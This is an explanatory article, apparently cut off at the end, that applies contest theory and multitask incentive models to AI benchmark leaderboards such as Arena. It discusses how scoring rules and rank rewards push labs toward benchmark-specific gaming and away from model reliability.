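# AI Benchmark Leaderboards as Contests: How Scoring Rules and Rank Rewards Steer What Labs Optimize

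## What makes an AI leaderboard a contest?

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some leaderboards rank models by their score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Others rank them by the votes of people who compare two models' answers. Customers, investors and journalists consult these rankings, so the companies that build the models (labs) gain from a high place. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies this kind of competition, in which rivals put in effort they cannot recover for a prize that only some of them will win. It helps explain when a lab gains more from working on its rank than from making its model more dependable.

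### From answers to a rank

On a fixed-test leaderboard, the evaluator (whoever runs the benchmark) gives every model the same questions and uses a scoring rule to turn each model's answers into a score. A common rule gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, then takes the average, so a model that answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 87 percent. The evaluator then ranks the models by score.

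Averaging and sorting both lose information. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plain average treats every question as equally valuable, whether or not anyone outside the test cares about what it covers. Sorting then discards the gaps between scores, so a model ranks first whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

Luck also affects the ranking, because a test includes only a sample of the questions it could ask. The top model is more likely than the others to have been given questions that happened to suit it, so its score tends to overstate its ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) (SOTA is short for "state of the art") examined 14 benchmarks for this effect. In seven, the top model's score needed a correction of more than one percentage point, and in 12, the test could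 not firmly separate several of the leading models.

The best-known leaderboard based on votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the site when it had collected about 240,000 votes, and found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a famous name cannot sway it.

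Arena calculates its rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings of chess players. It doesn't simply count wins, because a model could win often by meeting weak opponents. The method gives each model a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. It then finds the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that never met can still be ranked against each other because they have opponents in common. Before publishing the numbers, Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000, which only puts them in the range of chess ratings.

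Giving each model a single score involves a strong assumption. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats all votes as coming from one average person. In the paper's hypothetical example, 60 percent of users rank six models in one order and 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. Bradley-Terry reproduces the majority's order, so a user in the minority who tries the top three models on the leaderboard gets the three they like least.

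Labs also have to prepare differently for the two kinds of leaderboard. The questions on a fixed test don't change, so a lab can prepare for that sort of question. Arena's users ask new questions every day, so a lab that wants to rank higher has to learn what voters like. An Arena score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, while a score of 87 percent on a fixed test stays the same when a stronger rival arrives.

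### Who sets the score and who sets the reward

The evaluator sets the scoring rule. The rank reward is what a lab gains from holding a given place, and it comes from other people, such as customers who choose a model, investors who back a company, and reporters who write about whoever is first. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to come from the leaderboard.

In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led Arena with 1,503 points, followed by xAI's with 1,495 and Google's with 1,494, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. On the chess scale, an eight-point lead means that voters who express a preference choose the leader about 51 times in 100. The table below uses invented rewards to illustrate how unequal the prizes can be when the scores are nearly the same.

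| Place | Arena score | Supposed rank reward | Reward gap to the place below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,503 | $100 million | $70 million |
| Second | 1,495 | $30 million | $10 million |
| Third | 1,494 | $20 million | |

The reward gap is the difference in rank reward between one place and the place below it. On these figures, the second lab is eight points short of an extra $70 million, and the third lab is one point short of an extra $10 million. If customers paid in proportion to the score, an eight-point lead would earn a lab only about half a percent more. A leaderboard is a rank-order contest to the extent that customers reward a lab's place instead of its score.

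Either rule can change without the other. Arena could double every score, and the order and the rewards would stay the same. Newspapers could report the top three models instead of only the winner, which would change the rewards without changing any score. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) builds this separation into its formal model of benchmarking, in which the designer picks the evaluation procedure but doesn't control what a higher rank is worth to a lab. Its two simple examples of reward rules are winner-take-all, where only first place gets a reward, and top-k, where the first k places get equal rewards and the rest get nothing.

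An evaluator can still influence how people read a ranking. Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. If each of the three scores above were uncertain by five points in either direction, the ranges would overlap and each model would have a rank spread of one to three. Arena nonetheless sorts the list by a unique rank, so a hurried reader still sees a single winner.

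It is harder to say how large the real rewards are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena as having enormous influence over the press, the industry and academic research. Stanford HAI suggests that as the leading models become harder to tell apart, cost, speed and reliability may matter more to users. If so, first place should matter less relative to other reasons for choosing a model, and labs should have less incentive to compete for it.

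### Three models of a contest

Economists mostly use three models of contests. In all three, players exert effort that they cannot recover, and each player's chance of winning depends on their effort relative to the others' (Sheremeta 2013, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*). Labs fit this description well enough. A lab cannot recover the money it spends on a training run, whether or not its model comes first.

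Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed the **rank-order tournament** in 1981 as a model in which performance is effort plus luck, and the best performance takes the largest prize. Economists use it to study competition for promotion inside firms. On a leaderboard, the luck corresponds to noise in the scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The tournament doesn't account for a lab making more than one attempt. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a lab test several unreleased variants of a model before it makes one public.

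The **lottery contest**, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, works like a raffle in which more effort earns more tickets. A lab that spends $2 million against a single rival's $1 million has a two-in-three chance of winning. This suits the long race to build the next leading model, where a bigger research budget improves the odds but doesn't guarantee success. It suits the ranking itself less well, because once the scores are in, the highest ranks first and chance plays no part. The simple version also has only one prize, while a leaderboard may reward every rank.

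In an **all-pay auction**, the contestant who puts in the most effort always wins, and nobody gets their effort back, win or lose. This resembles a large fixed test where luck matters little and a tiny lead decides the order. Chen and colleagues model leaderboards in a similar way. A lab's score depends only on its model's ability and the work it puts into that particular benchmark, so a lab that wants to move up needs just enough extra work to pass the lab above it. Unlike in the simplest all-pay auction, their labs start with models of different ability.

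The lottery, the all-pay auction and the tournament are closely related. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) treats the first two as settings of one formula, with a parameter for how sharply the odds respond to effort. At a setting of one, a lab that puts in twice as much effort as its only rival wins two times in three. At two it wins four times in five, and at infinity it always wins, which is the all-pay auction. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that the lottery can also be derived from the tournament by assuming a particular distribution of luck. The choice among the models therefore depends largely on how much luck, rather than effort, determines a lab's rank, and that will differ from one leaderboard to the next.

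Some features of real leaderboards fit none of the three in their basic form. Labs can enter repeatedly, for example. Singh and colleagues report that a Google model reached the top of Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model regained first place a day later. A model of a contest with one round and one winner cannot describe that. Chen and colleagues also leave repeated submissions out of their model, and defend the simplification as a baseline for asking whether the competition can ever settle. Labs also compete on many leaderboards at once. They can put more work into one benchmark than another, so the same models may rank differently on each.

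The basic models also have only one kind of effort. For leaderboards this may be the most serious omission, because a lab chooses what to work on as well as how hard to work. Recent papers have started to model that choice. In *Performance Manipulation* (2026), each player divides effort between creative work, which draws on the player's own expertise, and mechanistic work, which needs no such expertise and which better AI makes more productive. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), developers with different strengths divide their resources among several capabilities while facing the same benchmark.

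### Equilibrium, gaming and reliability

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. It can hold even when every competitor would be better off under a different set of choices. Sheremeta describes an early experiment that used a lottery contest with two players and a prize of $8. If each player spends $2, each has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of $2. A player who alone raised its spending to $3 would expect $1.80, and one who alone cut it to $1 would expect about $1.67, so neither changes. If neither spent anything, the odds would still be even and each would expect $4. That outcome is hard to reach because when one player spends nothing, the other can win outright by spending a cent.

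The same test applies to the three labs in the table. If the second lab could pass the first for $40 million, it would gain $70 million, and the current order would not be an equilibrium. If moving up always cost a lab more than it brought in, no lab would move.

Players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of the 30 lottery experiments that Sheremeta reviews, and the median excess was 72 percent. In one experiment, more than 40 percent of participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing, apparently for the sake of winning. In tournament experiments, however, average effort was close to what the theory predicts. Equilibrium therefore predicts the direction in which incentives push labs better than it predicts how much they will spend.

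Benchmark-specific effort is work that raises a score without a comparable gain in general ability. A lab is gaming a leaderboard when it uses such effort, selective submission or manipulation to gain rank. Chen and colleagues gave models from the Qwen2.5 family extra training on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated that 18 extra training steps, at eight examples a step, were enough to change the ranking. They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves, and they don't consider it necessarily cheating, since benchmark rules often don't forbid it. As an example of selective submission, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

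A reliable model, as the term is used here, is right when it answers, and it abstains (by saying "I don't know", for example) when it is unlikely to be right. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The first answers every question and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second answers 75, gets 68 right and 7 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. Someone who had to act on the answers without checking them would probably prefer the second model, but a leaderboard that ranks models by their number of right answers puts the first one higher.

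## How does the scoring rule decide which abilities a lab works on?

A leaderboard that counts only right answers doesn't reward a lab for teaching its model to abstain, though the lab may do so anyway if customers will pay for it. Economists call this a multitask problem, in which someone has several jobs but their pay depends on only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the problem its standard form and introduced it with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores.

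### The multitask problem

Supporters of test-based pay expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and drop what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. A bonus makes people work more, but it also shifts their attention toward the duties it rewards. If that shift does more harm than the extra work does good, a flat salary is better.

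In their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a bonus for each thing the employer can measure. The worker puts effort into each task until the extra reward no longer justifies more effort. If time spent on a measured task makes an unmeasured one harder to fit in, the tasks are substitutes, and a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If work on one makes the other easier, the same bonus increases effort on both.

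*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this argument to AI, with the AI system as the worker and its designer as the employer. A designer who rewards a robot for fetching coffee has given it two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, but measures only the first. With leaderboards, the lab is the worker, and the evaluator and the people who reward a high rank together act as the employer.

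### An example of reliability crowded out

The following example is constructed for illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real lab. A lab decides how much measured ability, *a*, and how much unmeasured reliability, *r*, to build into its model. Its total cost is

½(*a*² + *r*² + 2θ*ar*)

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of ability or reliability takes more resources than the last. The number θ (theta) measures how strongly the two compete. When θ is positive, each unit of ability the lab adds increases the resources needed for the next unit of reliability, perhaps because both need the same researchers and computing power.

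The leaderboard brings the lab β for each unit of ability, and customers pay *m* for each unit of reliability. One more unit of ability costs *a* + θ*r*, and one more unit of reliability costs *r* + θ*a*. The lab stops where each of these equals what the unit earns:

*a* + θ*r* = β and *r* + θ*a* = *m*

Solving the two equations gives

*r* = (*m* − θβ) / (1 − θ²) and *a* = (β − θ*m*) / (1 − θ²)

The table shows the result when customers pay 1 per unit of reliability throughout.

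| Leaderboard reward β | Ability (θ = 0.5) | Reliability (θ = 0.5) | Reliability (θ = 0) | Reliability (θ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

With θ at 0.5, doubling the leaderboard reward triples ability and eliminates reliability. Customers care about reliability as much in the last row as in the first, but the lab now gains more by putting its resources into ability. To keep reliability at 0.67 while β rose from 1 to 2, customers would have to raise their payment from 1 to 1.5.

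When θ is zero, the leaderboard reward has no effect on reliability, and the lab supplies as much of it as customers pay for. When θ is negative, work on ability makes reliability cheaper, so a larger leaderboard reward improves both. The reward therefore reduces work on an unmeasured task only if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one more expensive.

If the competition is strong, even a small reward can make reliability disappear. With θ at 0.9, this happens once β reaches about 1.11. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the extreme case with a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and courteous. If every hour spent on punctuality is taken from care and courtesy, any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention to it. They suggest this is why home remodeling contracts rarely include such bonuses.

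Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes two ways to get more of a task that is hard to measure. One is to pay for it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, and the other is to pay less for the competing task. Suppose that in the example with θ at 0.5, society values ability and reliability at 2 per unit each, but customers pay only 1 for reliability because they can't easily see it. The value of the model minus the lab's cost is then 2.00 when β is 1, 2.17 when β is 1.5, and 2.00 when β is 2. The best reward for ability is therefore 1.5, which is less than the 2 that ability is worth.

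An employer could set the bonus at that level, but nobody sets β for a leaderboard. It depends on how many customers and investors follow the ranking, and on how far a small gain in ability would move the lab toward the next place. *Bonus Culture* (Benabou and Tirole, 2016) describes a similar problem in a labor market, where competition for talented workers escalates performance pay and shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. The parallel is loose because AI customers don't employ labs, but in both markets no single party can decide to weaken the incentive.

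### When the score itself rewards useless work

Holmstrom's lecture also covers a problem that remains when θ is zero. Suppose a worker can raise the measured result by useful effort or by manipulation, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. On a leaderboard, manipulation corresponds to benchmark-specific effort.

A made-up example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose each kind of effort costs half its square, and a unit of useful effort is worth 1 to society while benchmark-specific effort is worth nothing. If a lab earns 1 per point of score, it puts in one unit of each. This produces a value of 1 at a total cost of 1, so society gains nothing. If the lab earns only 0.5 per point, it puts in half a unit of each, producing a value of 0.5 at a total cost of 0.25. Society gains 0.25 under the weaker reward, even though the lab does less useful work.

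One of Holmstrom's examples is the Atlanta public schools, where investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test. Teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. He considers cheating a smaller problem than teaching to the test, which breaks no rule. The extra Winogrande training described earlier is the benchmark equivalent of teaching to the test.

### Do ability and reliability compete inside a lab?

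θ is plausibly positive for a real lab, because both kinds of work use the same researchers and computing power in the weeks before a release. Both also alter the same model, so training for one can undo training for the other. But a well-funded lab can hire more people for both, and a model that reasons better may also be better at spotting its own mistakes.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how training for accuracy affects abstention. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition math problems by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for each right answer. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, but since every problem had an answer, that reply never earned a reward. After training, the models' refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell, in the largest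 case by 80 percent or more. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused only 8 percent of a set of unanswerable math word problems.

The researchers then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Only a refusal earned the reward on these problems. The same Qwen model now refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on solvable problems was unchanged on one test but fell 5 points on a grade-school math test and 7 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest of the four models still refused only 4 percent of the unanswerable word problems, and it lost 10 points on the competition set.

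For the three larger models, θ looks positive but modest. Rewarding accuracy alone made them much worse at abstaining, and repairing the damage lowered their scores by only a few points. Those points can still matter to a lab on a crowded leaderboard, where they may separate first place from fifth. The experiment also covers only part of reliability, because recognizing that a question has no answer is different from recognizing that one's own answer is likely to be wrong.

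Other training experiments give conflicting evidence on even the sign of θ. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained two models to make fewer unsupported claims and to refuse unanswerable questions. On problems from AIME, an American math competition, one model's score rose significantly and the other's fell. *REIN* (2026) trained models to reflect on their answers and abstain when they judged them unreliable. Compared with the original models, accuracy on the questions they chose to answer rose by 14 percent on average, and effective accuracy rose by 7 percent even though the models skipped about one question in ten. A negative θ would produce gains like these, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the trained models received extra training that the originals did not, and a lab could have spent the same effort on accuracy alone.

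*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The tests used two benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a customer's booking. Each model attempted every task five times. The paper's definition of reliability is broader than the one used so far and includes behaving the same way on repeated attempts, coping with reworded instructions, and reporting confidence that matches actual success. Over the two years, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which barely changed on one of the benchmarks.

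We would expect this pattern if leaderboards drew effort away from reliability, but also if reliability were simply harder to improve. The details also complicate the first explanation. A ranking by accuracy doesn't directly reward calibration (the match between confidence and success), following rules, or consistency. Yet calibration improved noticeably and newer models broke fewer rules, while consistency hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues think labs probably worked on calibration and safety deliberately, which would mean that something other than accuracy scores motivated that work.

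### How much should each question count?

The evaluator can't change θ, but it chooses how much each question adds to the score. Haupt and colleagues use Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to work out the best weights.

Their lab can put effort into several activities, such as training on more text or practicing on worked examples. Each activity improves some questions' scores more than others, and each has a cost. Write **e** for the list of efforts, *A* for the table showing how much each effort raises each question's score, *C* for the costs, and *v* for the weights the evaluator gives the questions. The lab's best response is

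**e** = *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*

The term *A*ᵀ*v* adds up how much each activity contributes to the total score, and *C*⁻¹ scales that down for activities that require more resources. So the lab works on whatever raises the score most for the resources used. What society wants from the model isn't in the formula, so it can influence the lab only through the weights.

The evaluator in the model wants the weights that produce the most value for society, after subtracting the lab's costs and the risk it bears. They are

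*v*\* = (*M* + ρΣ)⁻¹*Mw*

Here *w* is the welfare value of improving each question. The matrix *M* = *AC*⁻¹*A*ᵀ is improvability, or how far scores move in response to incentives. It also shows which pairs of questions improve together because the same activity helps both. Σ is noise from luck in training and testing, and ρ is the lab's dislike of risk, which the paper writes as *r*.

For a single question with welfare value *w*, improvability *x* and noise *s*, the best weight is *v*\* = *xw* / (*x* + ρ*s*). If *w* is 1, *x* is 4 and ρ*s* is 1, the best weight is 0.8. If more noise raises ρ*s* to 4, the best weight falls to 0.5, because a heavy weight on a noisy question makes the lab's reward depend more on luck. Without noise, the best weight would equal the welfare value however hard the question was to improve, so improvability matters because it determines how much noise an evaluator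 should tolerate.

Weights can only favor abilities that the questions measure. If no question gives credit for abstaining, no reweighting will reward reliability, so the evaluator has to change how it scores each answer. In the basic model, the lab's reward is proportional to its score. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues model two labs competing for a prize and find that the formula keeps its general form.

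Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which benchmarks weight abilities differently from what customers need. Six simulated labs divide their budgets while 13 benchmarks score them on a mix of six abilities. The labs start with only a rough idea of the mix and revise it whenever a score surprises them. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated customers need, and less to communication early in a run and to safety later on. Labs that follow the scores therefore invest in the wrong mix, even if none of them tries to game a benchmark. The researchers chose the customers' needs by hand, so the mismatch is an assumption, and they offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test on real markets.

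### An audit of existing questions

Haupt and colleagues also estimated welfare value, improvability and noise for real questions from OLMES, a collection of well-known multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU (school and professional subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and MathQA.

The welfare analysis started from a survey of 1,500 workers, who had rated how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model then judged which types of work activity each benchmark question was most relevant to. Only 6 percent of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, when the model considered AI working alone. Between 27 and 29 percent fell on activities where workers wanted little AI involvement of either kind. In a panel of 317 questions, each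 of the 52 math questions had at least one general-knowledge question that ranked above it on both measures of what workers wanted.

The improvability estimates came from EvoLM, a family of models that researchers had trained with different amounts of pretraining (initial training on a huge body of text), supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards right answers). For each question, Haupt and colleagues estimated how much each kind of training raised the chance of a right answer, and converted the amounts of training into dollars. The costs below are for raising that chance from 0 to 1, so a gain of ten percentage points would cost a tenth as much.

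| Cheapest way to improve the question | Share of questions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

If every question counts equally, a lab following the best-response formula will put most of its effort into the questions in the first row. It will tend to neglect the questions that need pretraining, even if they matter more, because they cost 29 times as much to improve. This is a prediction from the cost estimates. The audit has no data on how any lab spent its money.

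Cost estimates for individual questions are also uncertain. One HellaSwag question about teaching tricks to dogs ranks as the 1,489th cheapest to improve, but the uncertainty range runs from 194th to 13,373rd. Fine-tuning is estimated to be the cheapest way to improve it, at $385 for a 10 percent improvement, yet the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of math problems. The model is very unlikely to have learned about dogs from them, and may instead have become better at answering questions in general. The researchers also left out questions whose scores fell with more training, which may make the remaining ones look easier to improve than they are.

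To measure noise, the researchers compared eight copies of a small model that differed only in the random choices made during training. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. HellaSwag uses wrong answers chosen to look plausible to weak models, so a slight change in the model could change which answer it picks. Under the formula, an evaluator should give such questions less weight than equally valuable questions with steadier results.

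All of these models are tiny by current standards. The cost estimates come from a model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the noise estimates from one with 410 million. Haupt and colleagues don't know whether noise would matter more or less in a leading model. Larger models may answer easy questions more consistently, but evaluators also give them harder ones.

The welfare measure is narrower still, since it reflects only workers' wishes and leaves out safety. Students, scientists and businesses might well value math more highly than workers do. The rankings also depend on which language model judges. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 produced welfare rankings that had correlations of only 0.67 and 0.50 with the old ones, where 1 would mean the same order.

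The audit's three estimates are proxies for the quantities in the formula. Haupt and colleagues don't use them to calculate *v*\*, which would require an estimate of how much labs dislike risk and a decision about whose welfare counts. An evaluator could use the audit to find questions that look weak on all three measures, but would still have to decide how much to reduce their weight.

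## Does a larger reward for first place produce more gaming or less?

A larger reward for first place gives labs a stronger reason to raise their rank, which they can do by gaming the benchmark or by building a better model. Two recent papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about which they will choose. Both assume that a high rank is valuable, but there is less evidence for that than the attention paid to leaderboards would suggest.

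### What a high rank is worth

Some of the most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* matched OpenRouter's traffic from January 2025 to September 2026 with Arena scores. The matched models handled about 71 percent of the traffic, measured in tokens (fragments of text that models process). Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70 percent of the matched tokens.

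That band is wide, since on the chess scale voters with a preference would choose the leader over a model 150 points behind about 70% of the time. The figure therefore shows that customers mostly use strong models, but not whether first place earns a lab more than fifth place does. Usage also became less concentrated. The effective number of models (the number of equally popular models that would give the same concentration) rose 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. That trend is hard to reconcile with a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

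These figures are also only correlations, and the paper doesn't claim that leaderboards caused the patterns it found. A good model attracts votes on Arena and customers on OpenRouter even if no customer looks at Arena. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and software chooses the model for some of its traffic. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) states that rank correlates with commercial adoption, but supports this only by citing a 2024 survey of methods for evaluating language models.

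*Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily OpenRouter usage in early 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google launched Gemini Flash 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers adopted improved models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. The releases differed in how far they drew users away from existing models and how far they expanded the market. This is closer to evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns the effect of a release as a whole. A new model can bring changes in quality, price, publicity and rank at once, and their effects can't be separated using this data.

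*The Trust Paradox* (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they use leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough way to narrow their options. Their final choice of model depended more on peers' recommendations. Eight researchers can't represent the whole market, but if many customers choose this way, a lab gains much more from making the shortlist than from moving from third place to first.

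People also bet on the rankings. Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january* lists $29 million of trading on which company would have the best AI model at the end of January 2026. The highest Arena score decided the winner, with alphabetical order as the tiebreaker. About a quarter of the trading was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which didn't win. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* counted only about $1.95 million of trading on two sites for the November 2026 market, before the month had ended. The betting shows that people care which company is first, but the money goes to other bettors, not to labs.

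None of these sources isolates the effect of rank itself. Publicity and investment are also hard to attribute to rank, because a lab with a much better model would attract reporters and investors even without a leaderboard. A convincing study would take models of nearly equal strength that luck had placed first and second, and check whether the first-place model gained more customers afterward. Until someone does this, the size of the reward gap is an assumption in every theoretical model of leaderboard competition.

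### A contest between two labs

Lazear and Rosen's rank-order tournament is a model of how a gap between rewards motivates effort. Haupt and colleagues adapt it to a benchmark with two equally capable labs. The lab with the higher score gets the larger of two rewards, and *G* is the difference between the rewards.

Each lab's score is its effort plus luck. Luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so one point of score equals one standard deviation of luck. The value of an extra point can be worked out in four steps.

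1. Lab 1 wins if its lead in effort is larger than any advantage that luck gives lab 2. The difference between two independent draws of luck has a standard deviation of √2.
2. Lab 1's chance of winning is therefore Φ((*e*₁ − *e*₂)/√2), where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two efforts and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below *x*.
3. One more unit of effort raises that chance by the height of the bell curve at (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/√2, divided by √2. Equal labs choose equal effort, so the relevant height is the one at the center, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.28.
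4. Winning is worth *G* more than losing, so the incentive per point of score is

β = *G* / (2√π) ≈ 0.28*G*

Each lab adds effort until the next unit costs β. In the earlier invented example, where first place is worth $70 million more than second, an extra point is worth about $19.7 million to a lab. Doubling that gap to $140 million doubles the value of a point to about $39.5 million. Giving both labs an extra $50 million would change nothing, because the gap would stay the same.

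This β plays the same role as the leaderboard reward in the earlier crowding-out example, where raising the reward from 1 to 2 eliminated reliability. Doubling the reward gap would be enough to do that.

The full version of the model has several activities, and some of them could be benchmark-specific. The labs' efforts are

**e** = β*C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*

which is the best-response formula from the previous section multiplied by β. A larger reward gap therefore scales up every activity by the same factor. If a fifth of a lab's effort is gaming before the gap doubles, a fifth of it is still gaming afterward, but the total is twice as large. On this model, a bigger reward for first place produces more gaming and more useful work in the same proportion.

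More effort isn't necessarily better for society. Haupt and colleagues assume that only the winner's model gets used, so the loser's effort is wasted. Suppose each lab's cost is half the square of its effort, and each unit of effort in the winning model is worth 2 to society. The best reward gap in this example is about 3.5, which makes β equal to 1. Each lab then puts in one unit of effort, the winning model is worth 2, and the labs' combined costs are 1, leaving a gain of 1. Doubling the gap raises β to 2. Each lab then puts in two units, and the winning model is worth 4, but the combined costs are also 4, leaving no gain.

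When the reward gap is larger than the best size, the evaluator should give noisy questions more weight than equally valuable steady ones, because luck weakens the labs' incentive to overspend. In the earlier model, the evaluator gave noisy questions less weight. The new result assumes that the evaluator cares only about the value of the winning model and the labs' costs. An evaluator who also wanted an accurate ranking might not want to give noisy questions more weight.

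The formula for β holds only if there is enough luck. If luck has a standard deviation of *s* instead of 1, then β = *G* / (2*s*√π), so halving the luck doubles the incentive. With a reward gap of 10, a losing reward of zero and the same cost (half the square of effort), β is about 2.8 when *s* is 1. Each lab spends about 4.0 for an even chance of winning 10, and expects a profit of about 1.0. When *s* is 0.5, β is about 5.6, and each lab would have to spend 15.9 for the same even chance. It would lose 10.9 on average, so it would do better to spend nothing.

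If one lab stops making an effort, however, the other can win with much less, so it becomes worthwhile for the first lab to compete again. There is then no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each lab chooses a fixed amount of effort rather than a random one. This case may be more realistic for a large fixed test, where luck has little effect on the ranking.

### Why labs may never settle

Chen and colleagues analyze a contest without luck. Each lab has a finished model whose underlying quality is fixed and known to the other labs but not to the evaluator. Each lab chooses only how much benchmark-specific effort to add. Its payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that effort, and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

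They make three assumptions about scores. First, a better model scores higher than a worse one after the same amount of preparation. Second, preparation has diminishing returns, and scores eventually level off. Third, a weaker model needs extra preparation to match a stronger one, and that extra amount doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

The researchers checked these assumptions with the Winogrande experiment and similar experiments on eight other benchmarks, using a model's size as a proxy for its quality. The Winogrande results fit all three assumptions. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training to match the 7-billion-parameter model at 88 percent accuracy than at 86 percent. But all the models came from one family, and rival labs' models may differ more in how they respond to preparation.

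From these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium must rank the models in order of quality. Suppose instead that a weaker model ranks one place above a stronger one, and the higher place pays $10 million more. The weaker model's lab must be spending no more than $10 million to hold that place, or it would let itself drop. The stronger model's lab could take the place by spending at most that much more, and usually less under these assumptions. It would therefore overtake, so the original ranking can't be an equilibrium.

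Once the order is right, the lab in last place gains nothing from gaming the benchmark, so it stops. The lab above it can then stay ahead without gaming, so it stops too. The same reasoning applies to each lab in turn up to first place. The only possible pure equilibrium is therefore one where no lab games the benchmark.

Zero gaming is an equilibrium only if, for every pair of labs with neighboring ranks, the lower lab's cost of overtaking the higher one is at least as large as the reward gap between them. If the cost is smaller than the gap for even one pair, the lower lab will game to overtake. There is then no pure equilibrium, because zero gaming was the only candidate.

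The next table works this out for five labs that compete for rewards totaling $100 million. The rewards and costs are made up.

| Reward scheme | Rewards from first to fifth ($ million) | Largest gap | Who gains by passing the next lab up for $15 million? | Who gains if it costs $8 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | Second | Second |
| Top two | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | Third | Third |
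| Even steps | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 10 | Nobody | Second, third, fourth and fifth |

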